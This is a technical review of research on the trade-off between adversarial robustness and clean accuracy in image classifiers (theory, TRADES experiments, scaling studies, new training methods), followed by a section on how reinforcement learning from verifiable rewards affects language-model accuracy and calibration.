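Another reason to think that an accurate and robust rule exists for photographs is that people recognize objects well and do not notice such small changes, as Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argued in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Tsipras and colleagues had already countered that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust rule can be accurate, but not that it can match the clean accuracy of the best models.

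### Too little data

Even if such a rule exists, a learner may not find it. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that the conflict disappears with infinite data if the correct answer never changes within the attacker's reach. The best possible predictor then has the same error with and without an attack. Any other predictor has at least as much error without an attack, and an attack cannot reduce it, so the predictor that is best without an attack is also best under one.

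With finite data, adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when this condition holds. Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for linear regression without noise. In a version of their example with invented numbers, the true rule is

y = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 2·x₃

The learner has one training point, (0, 0, 1), with the correct target of 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 2). The correct weights are (1, 0, 2), so only the first weight is wrong, by 1. When a second point, (1, 1, 0), is added with the correct target of 1, the same rule gives (0.5, 0.5, 2). The error in the first weight falls to 0.5, but the second weight, which was right by luck, is now wrong by 0.5.

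Whether this helps depends on the test inputs. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 10, the extra data, though correct, raises the average squared error from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. In this example, the error rises whenever the variance of x₂ is more than three times that of x₁.

Adversarial training also teaches the model that the answer stays the same close to each training input, which is correct but selective information. In another example, the true function is a staircase and the training points lie roughly on a straight line. An ordinary learner fits the line and does fairly well everywhere. Requiring the fitted curve to also be flat around each training point makes it bend to follow the steps, and it then goes badly wrong where data are scarce.

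More data can remove this loss of accuracy. Once the training points cover every direction in which inputs vary, the linear learner recovers the true rule exactly. Accuracy also never drops if test inputs vary equally in all directions. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew.

Unlabelled data can also help, through a method called robust self-training. A developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label extra inputs, and then trains a robust model on all the data. The added labels keep the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's on typical inputs. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method never increases clean error and makes robust error equal to clean error. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it improved both clean and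 robust accuracy over adversarial training alone, but clean accuracy remained below that of an ordinary network.

Tsipras and colleagues observed a seemingly opposite trend. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, and it lowered it only as the training set grew. The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, against a weak attacker, the accuracy loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. Against an attacker strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss remains even with infinite data.

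### A training loss that penalizes the right answer

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the conflict to how adversarial training measures robustness. Suppose an image x has a 90% probability of showing a cat, and a slightly altered version x′ has a 60% probability. A perfectly informed model would output those probabilities. The usual training loss compares the model's output on x′ with the true probabilities for x, so it penalizes the model for correctly giving 60% for x′.

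In symbols, let p be the true probabilities, q the model's probabilities and D a measure of the difference between them. The usual loss is the average over x of

the largest value of D( p(y | x), q(y | x′) ) over all permitted x′

Pang and colleagues proposed replacing p(y | x) with p(y | x′), and named the result SCORE. With this change, a model that gives the true probabilities everywhere has a loss of zero, so it is best for both accuracy and robustness. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 training examples, a small network came close to the true probabilities under SCORE but not under the usual loss, so a lack of data does not explain why the usual method fell short.

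Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so developers cannot compute SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues derived bounds on it that they could compute and, based on these, replaced the usual measure of difference with squared error. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, this change raised clean accuracy by about 2 percentage points and left robust accuracy about the same.

A new definition cannot remove every conflict, however. Suppose a spammer rewords a message until most messages like it are legitimate. Under SCORE, a filter that follows the true probabilities and lets the message through has made no mistake, but the user still receives spam. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by assuming that the most probable label never changes within the budget. Under that assumption, SCORE and the usual definition count the same classification errors, which let Pang and colleagues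 keep the standard test. But the assumption fails in the task with many weak features, where the attacker can make an input look exactly like one from the other class. Pang and colleagues also accepted that too little training data can still cause a trade-off under SCORE.

### When newer theory finds a cost

Several results from 2024 to 2026 give more general conditions for a conflict. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied simplified transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers learn a new two-class task from labelled examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. In the simplest version of Kumano's setting, each feature i has a signal of average size μᵢ and independent noise with variance λᵢ. The best weights for the features are

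without an attacker: μᵢ / λᵢ

with an attacker: μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. If every feature is equally noisy, the two rules weight the features in the same proportions, so robustness costs nothing. If features that carry signal differ in their noise, the proportions differ and clean accuracy falls. Kumano proved that this loss remains even with infinitely many training tasks and examples.

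An invented example with two features shows the effect. The first feature has a signal of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second has a smaller signal of 0.5 but much less noise, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of about 0.69.

| Classifier | Weights on the two features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 1 and 8 | 98.7% | 40.5% |
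| Best with this attacker | 0.50 and 0.47 | 92.4% | 69.6% |

Without an attacker, the second feature predicts the class better because it is so precise. But its signal is small enough for the attacker to reverse, so the robust classifier relies on it much less. The averaged weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues also have a small, precise signal, so an attacker can reverse it too.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, found a related condition that does not require a particular distribution. Robustness costs accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, meaning that small changes to the input can always change its output a lot. For regression, Bahmani proved that

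clean error + robust error ≥ 1/6 × average squared change in output that the attacker can cause

If every accurate predictor has a large value on the right-hand side, none can have low error on both measures. In linear regression with d uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a fixed ratio of signal to noise, accurate predictors fail when the attacker can change each input by much more than 1/√d, ignoring constant factors. With 10,000 inputs, this is roughly 0.01. The threshold falls as d grows because the effects of small changes to every input add up.

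High dimension need not make robustness and accuracy conflict, though. Bahmani describes work by Javanmard and Mehrabi on data generated by a few hidden variables. If these variables affect the inputs strongly enough compared with the attacker's budget, the gap between the best ordinary classifier's clean and robust error vanishes as the dimension d grows. Photographs might be like this, since a few facts about an object and its lighting determine many pixels.

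In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved limits on how far adversarial training moves a decision boundary when the classifier can take any shape. Within any bounded region, the most robust boundary stays within a constant times √ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary, or within a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. Both results require the two classes to be equally likely at the Bayes boundary and to become steadily less balanced on either side of it.

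Moving the boundary a small distance reduces accuracy very little, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the boundary. Under these conditions, the loss of clean accuracy in such a region should shrink roughly with the square of the distance and be almost zero for a small enough budget.

Their version for finite data is much less useful for images. The number of samples it requires grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d). For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 colour values and a budget of ε = 8/255, (1/ε)^(1.5d) has thousands of digits.

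The effect of more data also depends on how strong the signal is. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyzes a simple model in which adding hard training examples, whose signal is weaker than the attacker's budget, raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. When the signal is stronger than the budget, clean and robust accuracy move in the same direction. Collecting more data may therefore worsen the trade-off if most of the new examples contain signals that the attacker can reverse.

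### Too small a model

A classifier may also be too simple to represent a rule that is both accurate and robust. According to Morris and colleagues, Nakkiran proved in 2019 that accuracy and robustness conflict for linear classifiers on one task, and attributed the conflict to the classifiers' simplicity. Morris and colleagues describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as limited to linear classifiers too, but it covers every classifier, so using a more complex model would not remove the conflict.

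Raghunathan and colleagues doubted that limited capacity fully explains the trade-off in practice, because modern networks can fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. But fitting images robustly takes a larger network than fitting them without robustness. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness. For a broad class of distributions, a model that fits n training examples smoothly needs far more parameters than one that merely fits them, on the order of n × d for inputs with d values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 154 million. This figure is only a rough guide, because the result leaves out constant factors and real images may vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways.

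Fitting attacked training images also doesn't guarantee robustness on new images. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of attacked test images. The network was large enough to fit its training set, and its main problem was generalizing to new images. Yang and colleagues narrowed this gap with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

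A larger model can also improve robustness without removing the trade-off. In Kumano's setting, a transformer with enough layers can learn the most robust rule for each task, which a shallower one may not be able to represent. But if some features are noisier than others, that rule still has lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary rule.

### What a larger model or more data could remove

These results point to four causes of conflict, which call for different remedies.

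| Cause | What goes wrong | Could a larger model remove it? | Could more data remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | The attacker can make inputs from one class look like another | No | No |
| Limited data | An accurate and robust rule exists, but the data do not determine it | Not by itself | Yes |
| Limited capacity | Such a rule exists, but the model cannot represent it | Yes | No |
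| Training method | The data and model are adequate, but training leads to a different rule | Not reliably | Not reliably |

When the data distribution causes the trade-off, only a change to the task can help. A weaker attacker or a new measurement that is precise and hard to alter would be enough. In the task with many weak features, a second reliable feature like the first would reduce the need for the weak ones. When the training method is the cause, a developer needs a different loss or algorithm. For example, if a loss penalizes the true probabilities, a model that minimizes it will not learn them, however many examples it is trained on.

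The causes can also occur together. A developer who doubles the training set may find the model is now too small to fit it smoothly, and one who enlarges the model may find the data no longer determine a good rule. So if one of these changes does not reduce the loss of accuracy, the distribution is not necessarily the cause.

Theory does not settle which cause matters most for photographs at the usual perturbation sizes. The shrinking loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the large gap in robust accuracy between training and test images both suggest that limited data is part of the cause. Where limited data or capacity is the cause, data and model size correspond to acquisition in the Y model, and a developer with more of both can improve clean and robust accuracy together.

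## Training experiments on robustness and accuracy in image classifiers

Theory does not settle how much clean accuracy a robust image classifier has to lose, but researchers can measure the loss by training networks that differ in only one respect. If the network and images stay the same and only the emphasis on robustness changes, that change explains any difference larger than the chance variation between runs. Researchers can also keep the training method fixed and change the size of the network or the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, more emphasis on robustness lowers clean accuracy, while a larger network or more data raises both clean and robust accuracy.

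### Changing the emphasis on robustness

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their division of robust error, turns the emphasis on robustness into a single number, β. For a training image x with the correct label y, the loss is

−log q(y | x) + β × the largest value of D( q(x), q(x′) ) over all permitted x′

Here q(x) is the set of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term is the ordinary loss, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The second term penalizes changes in the output under attack, and β is its weight.

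Suppose there are only two classes and the photograph shows a cat. Network A gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the original and 60% on the worst permitted alteration. Network B gives it 70% on both. With the usual choice for D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their losses are:

| Network | Ordinary loss | D | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
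| B | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With β = 1, training favours network A, which is more confident about the original image. With β = 5, it favours network B, which the attack doesn't affect.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. The budget was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with an attack that takes 20 small steps, each in a direction that raises the network's loss. This attack is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack. Seven of the ten results were:

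| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Every increase in β lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, and the correlation between the two across all ten networks is about −0.92. The gain in robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost was much smaller at the top of the range than at the bottom. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.18 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.39.

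How much clean accuracy falls depends on the task. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with perturbations limited to 0.1, raising β over the same range lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, while robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because digits are easier to classify.

Tsipras and colleagues varied the budget instead. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in three ways: on unaltered images, on attacked images, and on an equal mixture of the two. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent.

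| Budget in training and testing | Unaltered images | Equal mixture | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20, 0.99 | 90.13, 69.10 | 89.64, 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 92.20, 0.08 | 88.27, 55.60 | 86.54, 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 92.20, 0.00 | 84.72, 37.56 | 79.57, 41.93 |

Robust accuracy decreases down each column because the test attack also gets stronger, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Training on attacked images lowered clean accuracy by 2.56, 5.66 and 12.63 points at the three budgets. The mixture recovered some of this but lost a similar amount of robust accuracy. At 8/255, for example, it was 5.15 points better on clean images and 4.37 points worse on attacked ones.

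Training on attacked images barely lowers clean accuracy when the attacks are weak enough. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 20/255, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.43 points and raised robust accuracy by 39.1 points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy rose from 99.31% to 99.36%, a difference of only five images in 10,000.

Tsipras and colleagues also produced the trade-off without adversarial training. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens, first using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label and then adding weaker ones. Past a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, as their theory of weak features predicts. This suggests that the trade-off isn't just a side effect of training on attacked images.

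What a sweep over β traces, at least approximately, is a Pareto frontier for one network. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, describe a similar way to trace one. A researcher chooses a number ξ between 0 and 1 and trains the network to minimize

(1 − ξ) × loss on clean inputs + ξ × loss on attacked inputs

For any ξ, the parameters that minimize the weighted sum of the two losses must lie on the frontier, because any others that did better on one loss and no worse on the other would have a lower sum. Minimizing the sum for many values of ξ gives a curve. Training only comes close to the minimum, so a measured curve may lie somewhat inside the true frontier.

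Deng and colleagues also showed mathematically that, when the perturbation budget is very small, making a network as robust as possible increases its loss on clean data in proportion to the square of the budget. In the ℓ2 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, a fourfold increase in the budget, from 20/255 to 80/255, made the drop in clean accuracy about nine times as large. The next fourfold increase, to 320/255, made the drop only a little more than four times as large. Under a square law, the drop would become sixteen times as large each time, but the formula concerns loss rather than accuracy and holds only for very small budgets.

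### Changing the size of the network and the amount of data

In 2023 and 2024, two groups tested how far scale could improve robustness on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, kept β at 5 and the budget at 8/255. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images made by other AI models. They then fitted a formula to the results:

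loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, a and b are positive constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

According to the formula, a developer with more compute should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. The previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images. They then trained a larger network on 500 million images.

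| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 79 million parameters, compute of the previous record | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Larger network, more compute | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rose by 0.57 points and robust accuracy by 2.12 points, while the emphasis on robustness stayed the same. The network and the dataset both grew, so the comparison shows the combined effect of scaling both. It doesn't show that scale removes the trade-off, because the best ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, several points more than either network.

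Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much compute developers used. To find out why, three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. They judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

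This is evidence that the data distribution causes part of the trade-off at the usual budget of 8/255. For about 7% of the test images, an attacker with this budget seems to have changed or hidden what people see, even though the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between images of different classes had suggested that the budget is too small to turn an image of one class into another. A classifier cannot reliably give those images their original labels unless it ignores what they now appear to show. The estimate is rough because it relies on three people from the research team judging small, blurry pictures.

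The other group found that compute alone bought little. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks, varying their size, the loss, the strength of the training attack, the length of training and the use of synthetic images. Among the best networks at each level of compute, they found

robust accuracy ∝ compute^0.01

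Ten times as much compute in adversarial training multiplies robust accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that extra compute helps adversarial training less than ordinary training. For ordinary training, they relied on the faster growth reported by other researchers rather than on a matched set of their own networks.

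The low exponent that Debenedetti and colleagues found also depends on their training recipes. Networks trained with synthetic images gained more from extra compute, but they used only one million such images, a small fraction of what Bartoldson and colleagues used a year later. They also followed the published set-up for an earlier network, but theirs reached a robust accuracy of 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%. That gap is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a tenfold increase in compute.

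Still, both groups expected progress from scaling to be slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people on attacked images would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, while their best network took a little over 10^21. Progress since their 2024 record has been slow. The most robust model now on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, only 1.57 points higher, and almost the same clean accuracy.

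*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average success rate of several attacks falls by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in a model's parameters. But the models also differed in architecture and training, so this is a correlation across models. The attacks included random noise, masks and common image corruptions, so the average is not robust accuracy in the sense used here.

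*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment, though with text instead of images. It studies adversarial training of spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same amount of text. The compute needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.6. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for its defence, compared with ten times as much for its original training. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples, but each example took more compute to process. In this setting, defence required less compute relative to original training as models grew, but this is weak evidence of how much clean accuracy they lost.

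### Methods from 2026

Developers can also try to improve both robustness and accuracy by changing the training method. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) began with images that a network classifies correctly but can misclassify under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Changing the strength of the training attack on these images affected clean accuracy but hardly affected robust accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

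Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a tenth of the budget on the fragile images and the full budget on the others. It also crops or flips each image in two different ways, attacks both versions and blends the results. The loss penalizes any difference between the network's output on this blend and the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions.

In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". To an existing method with a single, robust teacher, they added a second teacher trained only on clean images. The student imitates the second teacher on clean images and the robust teacher on attacked images.

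The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for small networks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| New method and baseline | Baseline | New method | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT, against ordinary adversarial training | 82.92, 46.74 | 83.69, 47.94 | +0.77, +1.20 |
| RAAT, against Cons-AT | 83.42, 47.72 | 83.69, 47.94 | +0.27, +0.22 |
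| Two teachers against one, with all parameters regularized | 83.25, 51.81 | 84.02, 51.89 | +0.77, +0.08 |
| Two teachers against one, with only some regularized | 83.62, 51.78 | 84.38, 51.39 | +0.76, −0.39 |

RAAT and its baselines in the table were trained on the same images for the same number of passes, but not necessarily with the same compute. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, RAAT attacks two versions of each image, and Wang and colleagues did not compare how much compute each method used. Cons-AT, an older method, also attacks two versions of each image, so it is a fairer baseline. RAAT's gains over Cons-AT are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

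In some other tests, RAAT lowered accuracy on clean images. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, this accuracy was 59.89% with RAAT and 60.84% with Cons-AT, and the two methods were almost equally robust.

Students with two teachers trained on the same images as those with one, but the second teacher was another large network that had to be trained, so part of their gain may come from the extra compute. The advantage also depended on the student's size. When Takahashi and colleagues shrank the student to about one million parameters, its robust accuracy fell further with two teachers than with one. They suggest that a larger student can learn more from two very different teachers, which fits the idea that limited capacity contributes to the trade-off.

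A third method, SAFT, starts from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured which parameters respond most strongly to attacked images, then trained only about the top 5%. They left the rest unchanged, hoping to preserve what the network had learned about clean images.

On CIFAR-10 with the ViT-B network, SAFT was 3.04 points more accurate than LoRA on clean images and 2.83 points more accurate under a 20-step attack. LoRA is a common method for adapting a large network by training a small set of added parameters. Both methods started from the same network and trained on the same images for the same number of passes, but SAFT needed one extra pass to choose which parameters to train. SAFT uses less memory than training every parameter, but not less computation.

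These gains are larger than RAAT's, but LoRA is a weak baseline for robustness because it usually does worse than adversarial training of the whole network. SAFT made ViT-B more robust than whole-network training did, and came close to it on two other networks. The chosen parameters also affect clean accuracy. Setting the top 5% to zero in an adversarially trained ViT-B cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

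Other new methods still reduce clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports higher robust accuracy across several networks and training methods, but modestly lower clean accuracy.

When a method improves one property and worsens the other, its developers need to compare it with a baseline at several values of β. In the fourth row of the table, the second teacher raised clean accuracy by 0.76 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.39 points. Zhang and colleagues got a similar trade-off by lowering β from 4 to 3, which raised clean accuracy by 0.92 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.58 points. A developer might therefore get much the same result by changing β in the old method.

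A single combined score can hide the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The studies of RAAT and of two teachers both use the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is high only when both are fairly high. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, raising β from 1 to 4 increases the harmonic mean from 59.0 to 62.6 without a new method. By comparison, the best score with two teachers is only 0.2 points above the best score with one.

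### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

Changing β moves a network along its frontier between accuracy and robustness, while adding parameters, data or a better training method can move the frontier. A single laboratory can observe both effects by varying β and scale separately. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 with two networks trained on the same images, with the same budget and number of passes. The larger network was a WideResNet-34-10.

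| Network | Clean and robust accuracy with β = 1 | Clean and robust accuracy with a high β |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.01%, 44.68% | 81.72%, 50.64% (β = 5) |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 88.64%, 49.14% | 84.92%, 56.61% (β = 6) |

At β = 1, switching to the larger network raised clean accuracy by 1.63 points and robust accuracy by 4.46 points. But the trade-off remained within the larger network, where raising β lowered clean accuracy by 3.72 points and raised robust accuracy by 7.47 points.

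The correlation between robustness and accuracy across all four networks is about −0.39, even though the larger network was better on both at β = 1. The correlation is negative because the trade-off from changing β moved the scores more than changing the network did. If each laboratory published only its β = 1 network, a survey of the two published networks would find a positive correlation.

The results of Bartoldson and colleagues are also selective, because β, the weight on robustness, was 5 throughout. They show that scale can improve both robustness and clean accuracy at that weight. To find out whether scale also reduces the clean accuracy lost for a given gain in robustness, somebody would have to vary β at each size and compare the slopes of the frontiers. Bunzel's comparison with ordinary networks of matched architecture suggests that robust networks still lose some clean accuracy,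 but it doesn't show how that loss changes with scale.

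## Accuracy and calibration during the training of language models

Researchers can measure both accuracy and calibration throughout a single training run of a language model. Most recent studies that do this concern *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards a model for answers that a program has checked, such as correct solutions to maths problems or code that passes tests. RLVR raises accuracy a great deal, but whether it harms calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence and which questions they ask the model.

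A language model's confidence can mean its *token probability*, which is the probability it gave to the tokens (words and word fragments) it wrote. It can also mean its *stated confidence*, a number such as 0.8 that the model writes after its answer when prompted for one.

Concerns about calibration predate RLVR. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that the model was less well calibrated after post-training, the stage that follows learning to predict text. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites this report as evidence that reinforcement learning often worsens calibration. It also cites a 2023 finding that the stated confidence of models trained on people's preferences was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

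### Why RLVR concentrates probability on one answer

Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation. It then makes the model more likely to write answers with positive values and less likely to write those with negative values. If six of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct answer has a value of +0.25 and each wrong one a value of −0.75 before the division.

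The expected reward is the total probability of correct answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can maximize this reward by putting all the probability on one correct answer, but they acknowledge in an appendix that dividing it in any way among correct answers also maximizes the reward. A model can therefore maximize the reward without collapsing onto one answer.

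The training steps favour a collapse, though. In a simplified model with a separate score for each answer, a step changes each score in proportion to

π × (R − A)

where π is the answer's probability, R is its reward and A is the average reward. Suppose two different correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so the scores change by +0.12, +0.04 and −0.16. Both correct answers earn the same reward, but the more common one gains three times as much because the model writes it three times as often. Over many steps it pulls ahead.

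When the model is unsure, it earns the most reward by always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it often has to choose between two answers, where the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If it always gives the first, its accuracy is 60%, but the token probability of that answer is then close to 100%. Its stated confidence need not rise, because the model could still write "0.6" after the answer and earn the same reward.

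In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with RLVR can give a narrow range of answers. They trained the model on medical cases, many of which have several acceptable diagnoses. Thirty of its answers contained about four different diagnoses on average, compared with about eight from a model they trained to list three different diagnoses at a time.

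### Calibration during a run

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. They tested it on AIME24, the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics competition. Mean confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%.

To measure overconfidence, they added up the calibration gaps only in bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average over five maths benchmarks, and from 0.431 to 0.505 on AIME24 alone. However, ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 over the five benchmarks, as mean accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

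The rise in overconfidence is hard to interpret. Under the published formula, the overconfidence measure sums only some of the terms in ECE and so cannot exceed it, yet after training overconfidence was 0.362 and ECE was 0.248. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the overconfident predictions. On AIME24, accuracy also rose more than mean confidence, which should have narrowed the gap between them. When measured with stated confidence, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363 and ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372.

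Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. On new HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. An overconfident model's ECE falls if its accuracy rises while its confidence stays high, but rises if training makes it more confident without making it more accurate.

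A low ECE doesn't mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so researchers also use *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the run by Ma and colleagues, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, and on HotpotQA it fell from 0.54 to 0.50. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, but in their runs AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.775. These results don't settle whether RLVR makes a model worse at recognizing its own errors.

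### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues also argue mathematically that, in an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the change that most improves calibration. For a single question, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y. Let R(y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let φ(y) be the confidence attached to it. Then

accuracy A = Σ π(y) R(y)

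mean confidence C = Σ π(y) φ(y)

A small training step of size s that raises accuracy makes correct answers more probable and wrong ones less probable:

new π(y) = π(y) × [1 + s × (R(y) − A)]

Putting the new probabilities into the two sums gives

change in A = s × Var(R)

change in C = s × Cov(R, φ)

If correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, the covariance is positive, so the step also raises mean confidence. In an overconfident model, mean confidence is already above accuracy, so raising it moves it further from the original accuracy. A step that lowers mean confidence by making high-confidence answers rarer would also lower accuracy, because those answers are correct more often than the others.

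Let ℓ be the calibration loss, which grows as C moves away from A. The alignment between the two directions of improvement is

−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ)

where ∂ℓ/∂C is the rate at which the loss grows as C rises. A negative result means that the two directions conflict. This happens under two conditions: the model is overconfident, which makes ∂ℓ/∂C positive, and confidence and correctness are positively related. If the model is underconfident, ∂ℓ/∂C is negative and the result is positive, so the same step helps both accuracy and calibration.

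The proof treats A as a fixed target for C, although the training step also changes A. This matters a great deal in an example where a training step raises the model's probability of answering correctly from 0.6 to 0.66.

| Confidence in correct and wrong answers | Gap before the step | Gap after, against the old accuracy | Gap after, against the new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 (overconfident) | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.206 |
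| 0.5 and 0.4 (underconfident) | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.194 |

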